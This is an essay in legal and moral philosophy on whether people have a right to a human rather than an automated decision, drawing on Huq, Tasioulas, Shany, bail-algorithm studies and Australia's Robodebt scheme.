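The best case for human review in Huq's article is a true story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, but she made no progress until one conscientious official looked into it.

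Huq doesn't deny that the official helped Taylor, but he expects more mistakes overall if everyone in her position could demand an official. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He also cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made the predictions less accurate.

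Huq also objects to a narrower right, only for people whom the program has refused. He suspects that whether people appealed would depend more on their money and education than on the merits of their cases. Some appellants would lie, and officials couldn't always tell. In many cases the official would also have nothing to add, because the law fixes in advance which facts count. If a program ignores a fact that matters, Huq would rather correct the program for everyone than correct its results one person at a time.

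This last argument leaves out how agencies discover that a program doesn't account for something. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults, and Taylor's case is a good example. She also needed somewhere to live before the engineers had finished fixing the program.

Huq says the important question is whether a flawed system judged Taylor, not whether it made a mistake about her. Suppose a clerk swaps two digits in the fruit picker's bank records and an otherwise excellent program stops her payments. No system avoids every slip, so the agency may not have wronged her by using this one. But once she points out the slip, the agency surely owes her a correction, though a second program that compares the records with her bank statement might make it.

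### How the state decides

Perhaps the state owes people reasons for its decisions, and a program has none. Huq answers that states often act without giving reasons. For example, police stop people in the street without written justification, and the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explaining why. He adds that programs do rest on reasons, which their designers supplied in advance.

Perhaps the state owes each person an individual judgement. Huq notes that a program can use individual evidence and that humans often generalise, but he finds one real difference between individual evidence and generalisations. Suppose a man's laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. While he is out, he guesses that it is blue now, and his friend walks past it and it looks blue to her. If it was actually another colour, he was just unlucky, but there is probably something wrong with her eyesight.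 Her evidence depends on the actual colour in a way that his doesn't. If courts punished people on evidence like his, they would deter nobody, because behaving well wouldn't change a person's odds of being punished.

Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, but this overlooks a complaint the individual can have. If nine of the ten men in a room took part in a burglary and a court convicts the tenth on that basis alone, he can object to his conviction whatever its effect on deterrence. But his complaint is about the evidence, and he could make it equally well against a human judge.

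Huq considers wider effects of human decisions, such as keeping law open to change and limiting the power that data gives to governments. He also thinks that keeping humans involved in drone strikes might lead armies to launch fewer of them. Those may be good reasons to employ people in particular roles. But a right that individuals can choose not to use is an unreliable way to achieve any of this. Restraining a government, for example, would depend on enough welfare claimants asking for an official.

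### A right to a better decision

Huq proposes that people might instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a program well calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq would also require the program to avoid flawed data, meet the normal standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that many government programs are highly flawed, and he offers the idea as a provocation that needs more work.

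The fruit picker would benefit from such a right. She could challenge the formula that averages her income, and if she won, it would help every other seasonal worker. But she would first need to know how the program performs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, that very few validation studies report calibration even in its narrow sense.

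Huq says machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what the program should predict, or where the decision has a moral component. The length of the burglar's sentence has an obvious moral component, so Huq has his own reason to keep a program from setting it. But this reason is technical. It gives the burglar no right to a human decision, and better technology could weaken it.

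Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and draws a broader conclusion from it. People should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He expects that some of them will eventually demand machines, especially where human officials are cold or take years. As evidence that people can like automation, he mentions that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. (The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since people who shop on eBay constantly are the likeliest to have had a dispute.)

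His version has an advantage over Huq's because it would let the fruit picker demand a program if the officials were careless, or an official if the program was unreliable. Wherever humans decide better, the right to a better decision would then imply a right to a human one.

### Who decides better?

For years the main evidence that machines decide better came from a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. Judges had to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The researchers trained a program on the same cases and compared its choices with the judges'.

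Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers could partly get around this because cases were assigned to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Defendants jailed by strict judges therefore resembled some of those released by lenient judges, and the researchers could see how the released ones had behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what they would have done.

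By one estimate, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release dangerous defendants who had been arrested for something minor. A program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, perhaps because it copied their general habits without their lapses.

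The figures are impressive, but they come from a simulation, and "crime" mostly meant failing to turn up in court. The legal question was also unusually narrow, whereas a judge passing sentence has to think about more than the risk of reoffending.

Later research has been less favourable to machines. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a machine decide where they made those mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing all human decisions would help depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

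The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk. It covered 1,891 cases, and the court saw the score in some of them, chosen at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions made with the score were no more accurate than decisions made without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, also estimates that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made decisions worse. Language models have improved a great deal since, so that result is little evidence about current ones, but the score is still typical of the tools courts use, most of which are old-fashioned formulas rather than machine learning.

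Even the working tools are far from exact. A common measure is how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who didn't. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time. In a review of six tools used before trial, the figures ranged from 64% to 73%.

So some programs decide some questions better than some judges do. Almost all of this evidence concerns crime in the United States. A program made better bail decisions than judges in a simulation, but it would be rash to assume that software would therefore judge welfare claims more accurately than officials do.

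### Do human overseers catch the mistakes?

A government could try to combine the strengths of people and programs by having an official check the program's decisions. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) summarises Ben Green's 2022 review of research on this kind of oversight. Green found that people readily defer to automated systems and miss their errors, and that when people do overrule the systems, they often make the result worse. Warnings don't seem to help much. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin court required judges to receive warnings about the limits of the risk score, but in an experiment the same warnings didn't significantly change participants' decisions.

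In experiments, algorithmic advice has had modest effects on people's predictions of reoffending. In one, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they were still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone.

Newer research from real courts suggests that officials don't simply obey the machine. In the bail trial, the court followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence fell over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes opposite tendencies in the wider research. Some people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still better than they are, while others trust it more than they would trust a person giving the same advice.

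These findings are compatible, because an overseer can be willing to disagree with a program and still be bad at knowing when to. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm and found that some of them did better than the algorithm. Those judges were more likely to jail defendants when the file showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address did little to predict misconduct. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it implies that a court would gain more from finding out who is good at overriding than from letting every judge do it.

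Good oversight also takes a lot of staff time. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that an organisation with enough reviewers to stand behind every decision wouldn't need the machine, because the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. That exaggerates, since checking a decision can be quicker than making it. But the argument does apply to an official who approves four hundred recommendations in a morning, because reviewing each one properly would take far more time.

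In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl assesses Article 22 of the GDPR against the purposes people have had for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the automated process, instead of relying on one person inside it. In a welfare agency, this might mean that claimants help choose the formula and can contest its results, and that a regulator can suspend it.

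His conclusion is about a legal right with wide exceptions and little enforcement. A moral right could survive the failure of a law meant to protect it, as the right to a fair trial survives bad courts. Still, if half a century of legislation hasn't produced a legal right that works, anyone who proposes a new version should explain what it would do differently.

### A thousand claims

Suppose a thousand people claim a benefit, and all of them are entitled to it. Officials would wrongly refuse 150 of them, and a program would wrongly refuse 100. If the law bans the program, 50 more people go without money they are owed.

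Officials and the program would not necessarily refuse all the same people. Perhaps both would refuse the same 70, officials alone would refuse another 80, and the program alone another 30. Banning the program would then spare the 30 but harm the 80. Each of the 80 could make the same complaint about the ban that each of the 30 could make about the program.

The 80 have a right to their benefit, so a defender of the ban has to explain to them why they should lose it to protect someone else's right to a human decision. Rights are supposed to outweigh savings of public money, but that doesn't answer the 80, who aren't asking the government to save money.

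Before the agency decides, nobody knows who is in which group. Every claimant faces a 15% risk with an official and a 10% risk with the program. A woman who cares a lot about having a person read her file might reasonably accept the extra five percentage points of risk. A ban would impose that extra risk on everyone, including claimants who don't mind a machine deciding as long as they are paid quickly.

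An opt-out lets each person choose between the program and an official. If 200 people ask for an official, officials will wrongly refuse about 30 of them, while the program would have wrongly refused 20. The other 800 can still expect 80 wrongful refusals.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim | 150 |
| 200 people opt for an official | 110 |
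| The program decides every claim | 100 |

The people who suffer the ten extra mistakes chose to run that risk, just as a patient may choose the riskier of two operations. That makes the opt-out far easier to justify than the ban. The opt-out could even reduce mistakes if claimants knew something about their own cases. The fruit picker, for example, may realise that her odd earnings will confuse the program. If every claimant could tell which decider would get her case right, the only people to lose out would be the 70 whom both would refuse.

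But the choice excuses the agency only if claimants know the two error rates and are able to act on them. An agency that promised "personal attention" without mentioning the 15% error rate would be misleading them. Some claimants also have children, who will go hungry with them if the gamble fails. And if the agency paid for the extra officials by cutting everyone's benefits, the other 800 would be paying for a choice they hadn't made.

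Human review after a refusal looks even better at first. Suppose 80 of the 100 people the program wrongly refuses ask an official to look again, and the official corrects half of those mistakes. That leaves 60 wrongful refusals.

Huq would point out that this leaves out claimants who aren't entitled to anything. Suppose 300 of them appeal too, and officials wrongly accept 30. Review has corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If officials wrongly accepted 45, the total number of mistakes would rise, and on Huq's reasoning the agency should reconsider offering review.

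Counting mistakes in this way ignores that some are worse than others. A person who wrongly loses her only income may lose her home, while a wrongful payment costs the public some money. Criminal courts accept that they will free many guilty people to avoid convicting a few innocent ones. A welfare agency could likewise accept 45 wrongful payments to restore 40 rightful ones. Huq is right that wrongful payments may use up money that needy people should have had, but he would have to show that making these payments does as much harm as wrongly stopping rightful ones.

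### When other people bear the mistakes

Parole is different because a mistake can injure someone who has no part in the decision. Suppose a parole board releases 1,000 prisoners a year, and 150 of them commit a violent crime after release. If a program chose which 1,000 to release, only 100 of them would do so. Banning the program would then mean that 50 more released prisoners commit a violent crime each year.

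An opt-out loses its main attraction when other people also bear the risk. A prisoner can accept a greater risk that the board will wrongly keep him locked up, because he bears it, but he can't accept a risk of assault on behalf of whoever lives near him when he gets out.

A prisoner who can opt out of the program also has a motive to choose whichever decider is more likely to release him, even if that is worse for everyone else. One whom the program would rate as dangerous, for example, will ask for the board. If prisoners guessed well, more of them would get out than under either decider alone. The opt-out could then lead to more violence than banning the program, which would at least make every prisoner face the same board.

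The state could release a prisoner only when both the board and the program approved. That would protect the public, but it would keep more harmless prisoners inside, and those the board wrongly refused after the program had rightly approved them would have a good complaint. So in parole cases a defender of the right to a human decision can't rely on choice. He has to argue that the prisoner's claim to a human is strong enough to justify a risk to strangers, and the figures in this example make that very hard to believe.

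### What the comparison leaves out

All this depends on being able to count the mistakes. Solove and Matsumi, two privacy law scholars, think people assume too readily that this can be done. The case for automation, which they call the "Awful Human Argument", is that humans are bad at deciding and machines would be better. They agree that humans can be awful, but deny that machines do the same job without the flaws.

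Solove and Matsumi distinguish the question of guilt, which has a correct answer, from the question of how long a sentence should be, which may not. Three years might be right for a burglar if the aim is to deter others, but much too long if the aim is to reform him. Without agreement on the aim, nobody can say that a judge gets 15% of sentences wrong and a program 10%.

A program can predict whether the burglar will reoffend, and researchers can check such predictions. But his future partly depends on the sentence. He may learn a trade in prison, or he may lose his flat and befriend more skilled burglars. If a high score leads to a long sentence that leaves him unemployable, the program has helped to make its own prediction come true. Because reoffending is easier to measure than remorse, a court proud of its accurate predictions may also come to give them too much weight.

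They also argue that a consistent prejudice can do more harm than an erratic one, although people usually count consistency as a strength of machines. If one loan officer distrusts freelancers, the translator can try another bank, but if every bank buys the same scoring program, she will get the same answer everywhere. Variation among officers doesn't help someone who has nowhere else to apply, as in most welfare offices. The argument gives banks a good reason not to share a single decision-maker, whether it is a program or a person.

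None of this makes human judges good at sentencing. If there is no correct sentence, a judge can't claim to find it either, and large differences between judges are hard to defend on any theory of punishment. Solove and Matsumi have shown that anyone who says the machine decides better must explain what "better" means.

Tasioulas thinks a decision can be valuable because of how someone made it. In his view, a judge who answers to the burglar gives the burglar something that a correct sentence from a program doesn't. If he is right, Coglianese's right to a better decision settles very little, because everybody can agree that people should have better decisions, and Tasioulas can add that a human decision is sometimes better because a human made it.

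How much accuracy is worth giving up for a human decision depends on the case. In the example of the thousand claims, a human decision gives each claimant an extra one-in-twenty chance of losing a benefit, and many claimants would find that risk too high. The burglar has no such figure to weigh. So the argument for the machine is least precise in sentencing, where having someone answer for the decision also seems most valuable. The argument still has some force there, because people can measure how often two judges give similar burglars different terms. But a government that wanted to replace judges with a program because it is more accurate would first have to say what the program is more accurate about.

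### Who gets the human?

Even if humans and machines decided equally well on average, it would matter who got a human decision and who got a machine's. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque, in *Analog Privilege*, describes how well-connected people avoid automated systems that everyone else must accept. She reports that some American child welfare programs flag poor families who use public insurance for mental health care, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in the data. Wealthy litigants hire lawyers, while poorer ones make do with legal software. Social media companies use automated moderation on ordinary users but have people review the posts of famous ones.

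Lévesque doesn't think that avoiding machines is always a privilege. Automated border gates began as a perk for frequent fliers, and the unlucky travelers were the ones stuck in the queue for a human officer. The powerful stand out because they can choose to join the systems that help them and stay out of the ones that police them.

An opt-out could make this inequality worse, even though everyone would have the same right on paper. A consultant whose tax refund claim fails knows she can ask for an official, has time to wait on the phone, and speaks like the person who answers. A fruit picker in the same position may not know she can ask. Huq has the same worry about appeals, and it is hard to dismiss.

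Whether the consultant gains anything depends on the officials. If they are less accurate than the program for everyone, she has used her advantages to get a worse decision. But they may make fewer mistakes than the program about people like her and more about people like the fruit picker. The program's error rate is 10% for everyone, while the officials' average of 15% could consist of 5% for confident professionals and 25% for claimants who struggle with the language. The professionals would then be right to avoid the program, and the other claimants would be much safer with it.

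Banning the program would send everyone to an official, which would end the consultant's special treatment but hurt the poorer claimants most. Making everyone use the program would protect them better, but would leave the fruit picker with a formula that can't handle her earnings. An agency that offers a choice could instead publish error rates for different kinds of claimant, tell people about the option when it refuses a claim, and provide an interpreter. It should also check who opts out, because if nearly all of them are consultants, the fruit pickers don't yet have in practice the choice they have under the rules.

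## When would it be a human right, and which decisions would it cover?

Some moral rights belong to only one person, such as a wife's right to the vows her husband promised to write himself, but a human right belongs to everyone. If the right to a human decision is a human right, the burglar has it, and so do a tourist, a stateless refugee and a man serving his fifth prison term. They can't lose it because of their status or conduct, so a state could not let a program sentence foreigners or repeat offenders while human judges sentenced everyone else.

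Most people never face a sentencing judge, but they can all have the right. Everyone has a right to a fair trial too, although it makes no practical difference until somebody accuses them of a crime.

A human right also gives every state a duty to secure it, which could be expensive. In the public lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) mentions that India has a backlog of 30 million court cases and Brazil one of 80 million. If everyone had a human right to a human judge in every case, India would have to find judges for all 30 million. A farm worker who had waited nine years for a ruling on her unpaid wages might object that this right was keeping her from her money. International law lets poorer states secure some rights gradually, such as the right to health, but a state can't jail a burglar now and provide a judge for him years later. The right is therefore more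 plausible as a human right if it covers few enough decisions for poor states to afford.

Universality also limits what the right can be based on. A right based on democratic self-government would not help a defendant in a dictatorship. Tasioulas told AI2050 he wasn't convinced that people have to be democrats or liberals to be appalled by an AI system with authority to imprison or kill people. If he is right, the right must be based on something defendants everywhere share, such as an interest in having somebody answer to them for the sentence.

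### How new human rights win acceptance

International lawyers have no agreed test for new human rights, but Shany finds a pattern in how supporters argue for them. Supporters make moral claims, for instance that the right protects something every person needs. They analyse a problem and argue that recognising the right would do more good than harm. They also point to broad political support. The right to a clean and healthy environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised in 2022, fits this pattern. Pollution harms people everywhere, the climate is getting worse, and many governments voted for the right.

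Shany thinks the right to a human decision already has the first two kinds of support. Lawmakers have objected that automated decisions can be arbitrary or discriminatory, and that they replace people with their "data shadows". They have also pointed to how quickly AI is spreading into areas such as policing and the courts. When Shany wrote in December 2023, lawmakers seldom claimed broad political support, but he expected this to change.

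*The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. But the support is weaker than the list suggests. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, calls the White House's blueprint "now-abandoned". The experts he consulted for the white paper broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that any treaty states did sign would be heavily diluted.

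Even solid support would not show that the right was genuine. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) calls his three criteria "mostly descriptive". They summarise how people have justified new human rights, and he doesn't claim that people ought to justify them this way. Governments could agree on a right because it was easy to announce, or reject one because it would embarrass them. The framework is therefore useful for predicting what the UN might recognise, but not for judging whether the moral claims are true.

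### The danger of inflation

Tasioulas has complained for years that people claim too many human rights. *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* (Schliesser 2023) quotes Tasioulas's definition of "conceptual overreach", which happens when a concept "absorbs ideas and demands that are foreign to it". In *Are human rights taking over the space once occupied by politics?*, Tasioulas warns that presenting political demands as human rights may blur the line between real rights and admirable aspirations.

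In a 2019 article, *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, Tasioulas says that international human rights law tends to confuse human rights with universal interests and values. Human rights come with obligations, while an interest may not. Everyone has an interest in being loved, for example, but nobody has a duty to love a particular stranger. Similarly, everyone may have an interest in a society where people deal with each other face to face, but that doesn't mean the electricity company owes each customer a human on the phone.

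This warning applies to some of the broader proposals. Shany's white paper combines the right to a human decision with his right to human interaction. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* proposes a right that also includes knowing when one is dealing with an AI and being able to make one's own decisions amid automated ones. These may all be good things to have, but a single right that contained them would make it very hard for a government to know what it had to do, or for a claimant to know when the government had failed.

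Tasioulas is proposing a new human right, so he has to meet his own standard. In the lecture, he says the right could impose duties to let people opt out of an automated decision, to let them appeal to a human, and to keep some decisions from machines whatever people prefer. This is broader than the right he described to AI2050. He excludes cases where people delegate decisions about their own lives, remarking that a man who hands his love life to ChatGPT may be "unromantic or even perverse" without necessarily violating anyone's human rights. The list of duties doesn't specify which decisions would give states these duties.

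A human right need not become a legal right. Tasioulas compares human rights law with contract law, which enforces many promises but leaves out those that are too trivial or too private. Awarding damages for every broken dinner invitation, for example, would not mean taking promises more seriously. Similarly, even if people have a moral right to a human decision in some minor matter, legislators could reasonably leave it out of the law.

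### How could a human right be new?

Tasioulas told AI2050 that AI seems to have given rise to this right, because no earlier technology offered a real prospect of replacing human decision-makers across so many fields. This sounds odd if people have the right simply because they are human, since a peasant in 1300 should then have had it too.

Someone could reply that she did have the right, but that it had no effect because no machine could sentence her. That is consistent, but it makes rights too easy to invent, since by the same reasoning she also had a right not to be sentenced by an animal.

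It makes more sense to say that the peasant had a more general right, perhaps that anyone who punished her should answer to her for it, and that this right has new consequences now that states can punish people by program. Existing lists of human rights contain many such consequences. Shany (2023), in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, points out that the Universal Declaration of 1948 dealt with problems of its time, including access to foreign media, the protection of trade unions and technical education. None of this would have meant much to the peasant. Everyone has a right to join a trade union "simply as a human being" in the sense that anyone who lives where there are unions has it, without any further qualification such as being a citizen or a man.

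Courts have used non-human procedures before, though. In medieval Europe, a court might make an accused person carry a hot iron and have a priest inspect the burn a few days later. If it was healing cleanly, the court found the accused innocent. People believed that God was the judge. The modern objection to the ordeal is that how a burn heals has nothing to do with guilt. This objection wouldn't apply to a program that examined the evidence more carefully than most juries, so whatever is wrong with letting it convict people must be something else. Tasioulas is right that AI raises a new question, because until now the alternatives to human judgement were so bad that nobody had to explain what was valuable about the judgement itself.

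### Do older rights already cover it?

Perhaps the right to a human decision is only a new name for the proper application of established rights. If a sentencing program is biased, the burglar can appeal to his right to equal treatment. If he isn't told the reasons for his sentence or given a hearing, he can appeal to his right to a fair trial. The fruit picker has a right to social security, and anyone whom an autonomous weapon might kill has a right to life. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* examines automated decisions under two of these rights, to social security and a fair trial.

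Shany accepts that existing rights cover a good deal, and he thinks an old right can extend to new situations as long as its purpose still applies. People need free speech on social media for much the same reasons as in newspapers, so that right only needed adjusting. In other cases, extending a right gives such inadequate results that people need a new one, and he puts automated decisions in this group. For example, the ban on inhuman treatment developed alongside the ban on torture, and nobody has yet interpreted it as a right to treatment by humans.

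But much of Shany's argument for a new right relies on familiar complaints about arbitrariness, secrecy, unreliability, bias and a lack of accountability, which he lists before the "inhumanity" of AI systems. A better program could remove most of these faults, and older rights already give people ways to demand one.

Even a program without these faults would leave nobody directly answerable for the burglar's sentence, and a new right would have to rest on that complaint. Lawyers might still bring the complaint under the existing right to a fair trial, arguing that everyone who drafted that right assumed judges would be human. The choice between the two rights would matter in litigation, but the burglar would need the same moral argument either way.

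Relying on older rights doesn't avoid rights inflation, either. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights “inflation”* distinguishes the complaint that people create too many new rights from the complaint that international bodies extend existing rights beyond what anyone intended. If judges found a right to a human loan officer inside the right to privacy, they would avoid the first complaint but invite the second. Shany warns that such readings can produce "mega-rights" that are hard to define or apply.

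### Four ways to draw the boundary

Defenders of the right differ on which decisions it covers. In his lecture, Tasioulas suggests decisions to kill, imprison, hire, fire or admit someone to university. Shany's longer list includes decisions about immigration status, welfare, promotion at work, credit and medical treatment, but he would leave out trivial matters such as the content of a social media feed. He would also count a recommendation as a decision if officials routinely follow it, so that a government couldn't avoid the right just by having an official sign off.

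The more decisions the right covers, the more human time it requires. Suppose 5,000 people apply for twenty jobs at a new supermarket. If somebody spent five minutes on each application, reading them all would take about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. The supermarket might reasonably prefer a program that removes applicants who can't work the advertised hours. An account of the right has to explain why a person must sentence the burglar but need not read every job application.

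Four criteria seem relevant to whether a decision would be covered: how much is at stake for the person's life, liberty or subsistence; whether the decision-maker can use force; whether the decision needs moral judgement; and whether the person can walk away.

| Decision | Serious stakes | Coercion | Moral judgement | No way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing the burglar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
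| Calculating the fruit picker's benefit | Yes | Some | Little | Yes |
| Refusing the translator a loan | Sometimes | No | Little | Usually not |
| Issuing a parking fine | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Offering a university place | Often | No | Some | Partly |

High stakes alone don't create a human right to a human decision. Some automated defibrillators analyse a collapsed man's heartbeat and shock him without anyone pressing a button. His life depends on the result and he never agreed to it, but hardly anyone thinks he has a right to have a bystander decide instead. Coercion isn't enough either, since an automatic level-crossing barrier stops drivers whether they like it or not. A program that awarded a school's kindness prize would be making a moral judgement, probably a poor one, without violating any child's human rights.

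A bad decision is worse when the person can't look for a better one elsewhere. But the lack of an alternative is mainly a reason for protections such as explanations and appeals. The taxpayer can't choose another tax office, so she needs a way to correct its mistakes, though she may not need a person to do the first calculation.

Moral judgement seems to matter most, because it is connected to answerability. Tasioulas says his reasons for the right have more weight when a decision is complex, involves several values and leaves room for reasonable disagreement, and when it seriously affects someone's interests or rights. Suppose the law allows the burglar to be sentenced to two, three or four years, and each term would be defensible. Somebody has to choose, and the burglar can sensibly ask that person why they chose as they did. If a benefit is $700 minus half of a claimant's earnings, the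 official who calculates it can only explain that she did the arithmetic correctly.

The right seems most plausible for decisions in which someone exercises coercive power over a person, the stakes are grave, and the outcome depends on a moral judgement about that person. Examples include sentencing, taking a child into care, and detaining a patient against her will. This boundary is vague, but the right to a fair trial also has a vague boundary.

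A government might try to get around this criterion by redefining the decision. Tasioulas complains that people who favour algorithms for bail often consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend. Judges also have to consider the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. A ministry could make bail easier to automate by defining it as purely a question of risk, but detention could still leave the defendant's children without anyone to look after them. So the criterion has to be whether a decision ought to involve moral judgement, and people will disagree about that too.

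### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the obvious test of whether the right covers welfare. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated data-matching to look for people it had supposedly overpaid. Ng and colleagues (2020) cite the scheme as an example of how automation challenges "existing substantive and procedural rights". The averaging formula in the fruit picker example comes from this scheme.

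Suppose her benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. She earned nothing in the thirteen fortnights when she claimed it, so she was paid the right amount. But the program credits her with $1,000 in each of them, calculates an overpayment of $400 each time, and sends her a demand for $5,200.

The first problem with this is the calculation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged earnings were not a sufficient basis for a debt. They would have been just as insufficient if an official had done the averaging by hand.

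The second is that she has to disprove the debt. Under the scheme, people had to show that they had not been overpaid, sometimes years later. The fruit picker would need old payslips from four farms, one of which has closed. Reversing the burden of proof is a serious injustice even when the debt is real, but it doesn't depend on whether a human is involved, since officials can also demand impossible evidence and a program can be written to leave a claim alone until the agency has evidence of its own.

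The third is that nobody looks at her file before the demand goes out. A right to a human decision directly covers only this one of the three. But if a program had used her actual earnings and correctly found that she owed nothing, it is difficult to see what human right the agency would have violated, even though no official had looked at her file.

Human involvement could still have prevented a lot of harm. An official who phoned one of the farms would have learned that she worked only half the year. That is a reason to offer a human check, but it is a weaker reason if better records make the call unnecessary.

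Welfare agencies also make decisions much closer to sentencing. Australian law allows the government to waive a debt in special circumstances. Suppose the fruit picker really was overpaid $5,200, because she failed to report some work while she was hiding from a violent partner. Someone has to decide whether it would be fair to make her repay it. No formula settles that, reasonable officials could disagree, and the answer may determine whether she keeps her flat. If the right covers any welfare decisions, it covers this one. The boundary therefore falls between different decisions in the same welfare case, rather than between courts and welfare agencies.

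### Speed cameras, fixed sentences and lotteries

In the abstract on OxTalks, Eggert suspects that the right may give people more than they bargained for. This is easy to test by checking whether the justification for the right also implies that arrangements nearly everyone accepts are wrong. If it does, a defender would have to give up either the justification or the arrangements.

If the right covers only grave decisions that need moral judgement, a driver has no complaint when a computer fines her for speeding based on a camera's picture, just as she would have none about a parking fine. But small decisions can add up. In England, a driver who collects twelve penalty points within three years normally loses her licence, and a courier could lose her job as a result. A court can let her keep the licence if losing it would cause exceptional hardship. This roughly matches the proposed boundary,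 because a person considers the hardship while the camera only measures the speed.

Tax formulas are similar because, although the stakes can be large, the formula leaves little to judge once the facts are known. Shany reaches the same conclusion about tax rates and parking tickets for a different reason, arguing that cost and scale can justify automation where people reasonably expect it, or come to expect it over time. Relying on expectations is risky, since people could get used to automated sentencing too. The availability of an effective appeal, which Shany says may also matter, is a better safeguard.

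Fixed sentences are a harder case for defenders of the right, because they rule out individual judgement without using a machine. Defenders could accept that such sentences violate the right. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty, partly because it left no room to consider the individual offender. Many people would agree with the court about executions but see nothing wrong with a mandatory one-week driving ban. Defenders can accommodate both views by limiting the right to severe penalties. But they should admit that this is a right to individual judgement, that legislators can violate it as well as programmers, and that quite a few existing criminal laws may do so.

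Lotteries seem to be the strongest counterexample to a right to a human decision. In 1969 the United States drew birthdays from a glass jar to decide which young men to call up first for the war in Vietnam. The stakes were life and death, the state used force, and the draw involved no judgement about anyone. If grave, coercive decisions always required a human decider, the lottery would have violated human rights in a way that a draft board of prominent locals would not. That seems backwards, since a board might spare men from influential families.

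The defender can answer that a lottery is appropriate when people don't differ in any relevant way, because a judge would have nothing to judge. Two healthy nineteen-year-olds have equal claims to stay at home. If one of them is the only carer for a disabled brother, he should be able to tell somebody before the draw applies to him. The same principle explains why chance is intolerable in asylum cases, where people's claims differ enormously. Tasioulas cites figures from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, showing that one American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another admitted 88%. The authors call this a kind of lottery and suggest that it may itself violate human rights. All those asylum seekers received human decisions, so a right to a human decision can't be enough to protect them.

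Tasioulas also suggests a way to avoid judging every kind of decision separately. Part of the right might be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which. One country could then automate immigration decisions and another could automate divorce. But if the burglar's country automated sentencing and kept human deciders for divorce, dismissal and child custody, it would satisfy this part of the right even though a program sent him to prison. The proposal describes a good that people share, like clean air, and could give legislators a reason to stop automating, but it can't replace the burglar's personal claim to a human decision, if he has one.

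### Can people waive it?

A person who waives a human right on one occasion doesn't lose it. But Shany sees a tension between the idea that human rights are inalienable and laws that make it easy to consent to automated decisions, partly because online consent is often a formality. He considers the GDPR's exceptions, including the one for explicit consent, too generous for a full human right. The African Union's data protection convention, by contrast, has no explicit consent exception.

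His own proposal is to respect people's choices where possible, including a clear preference for AI, but to give consent less weight where serious harm is likely. In criminal cases and life-and-death healthcare decisions, he thinks consent should sometimes not be enough, because keeping humans closely involved is important to society. That may be a good reason for a ban, but it rests on society's interests, not on a person's right to a human decision. If the burglar honestly prefers the program and the court refuses, the court is mainly putting other people's interests first rather than protecting his right against his will.

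A reason that does concern him is pressure. Suppose the court offers him a sentence from the program on Tuesday or a hearing before a judge after nine months in jail. Almost anybody would choose the program. If he signed the waiver, we would learn that he wanted to avoid the wait, but not what he thought of judges. Unless the court could offer both options within a similar time, it would be fairer not to let him waive the right.

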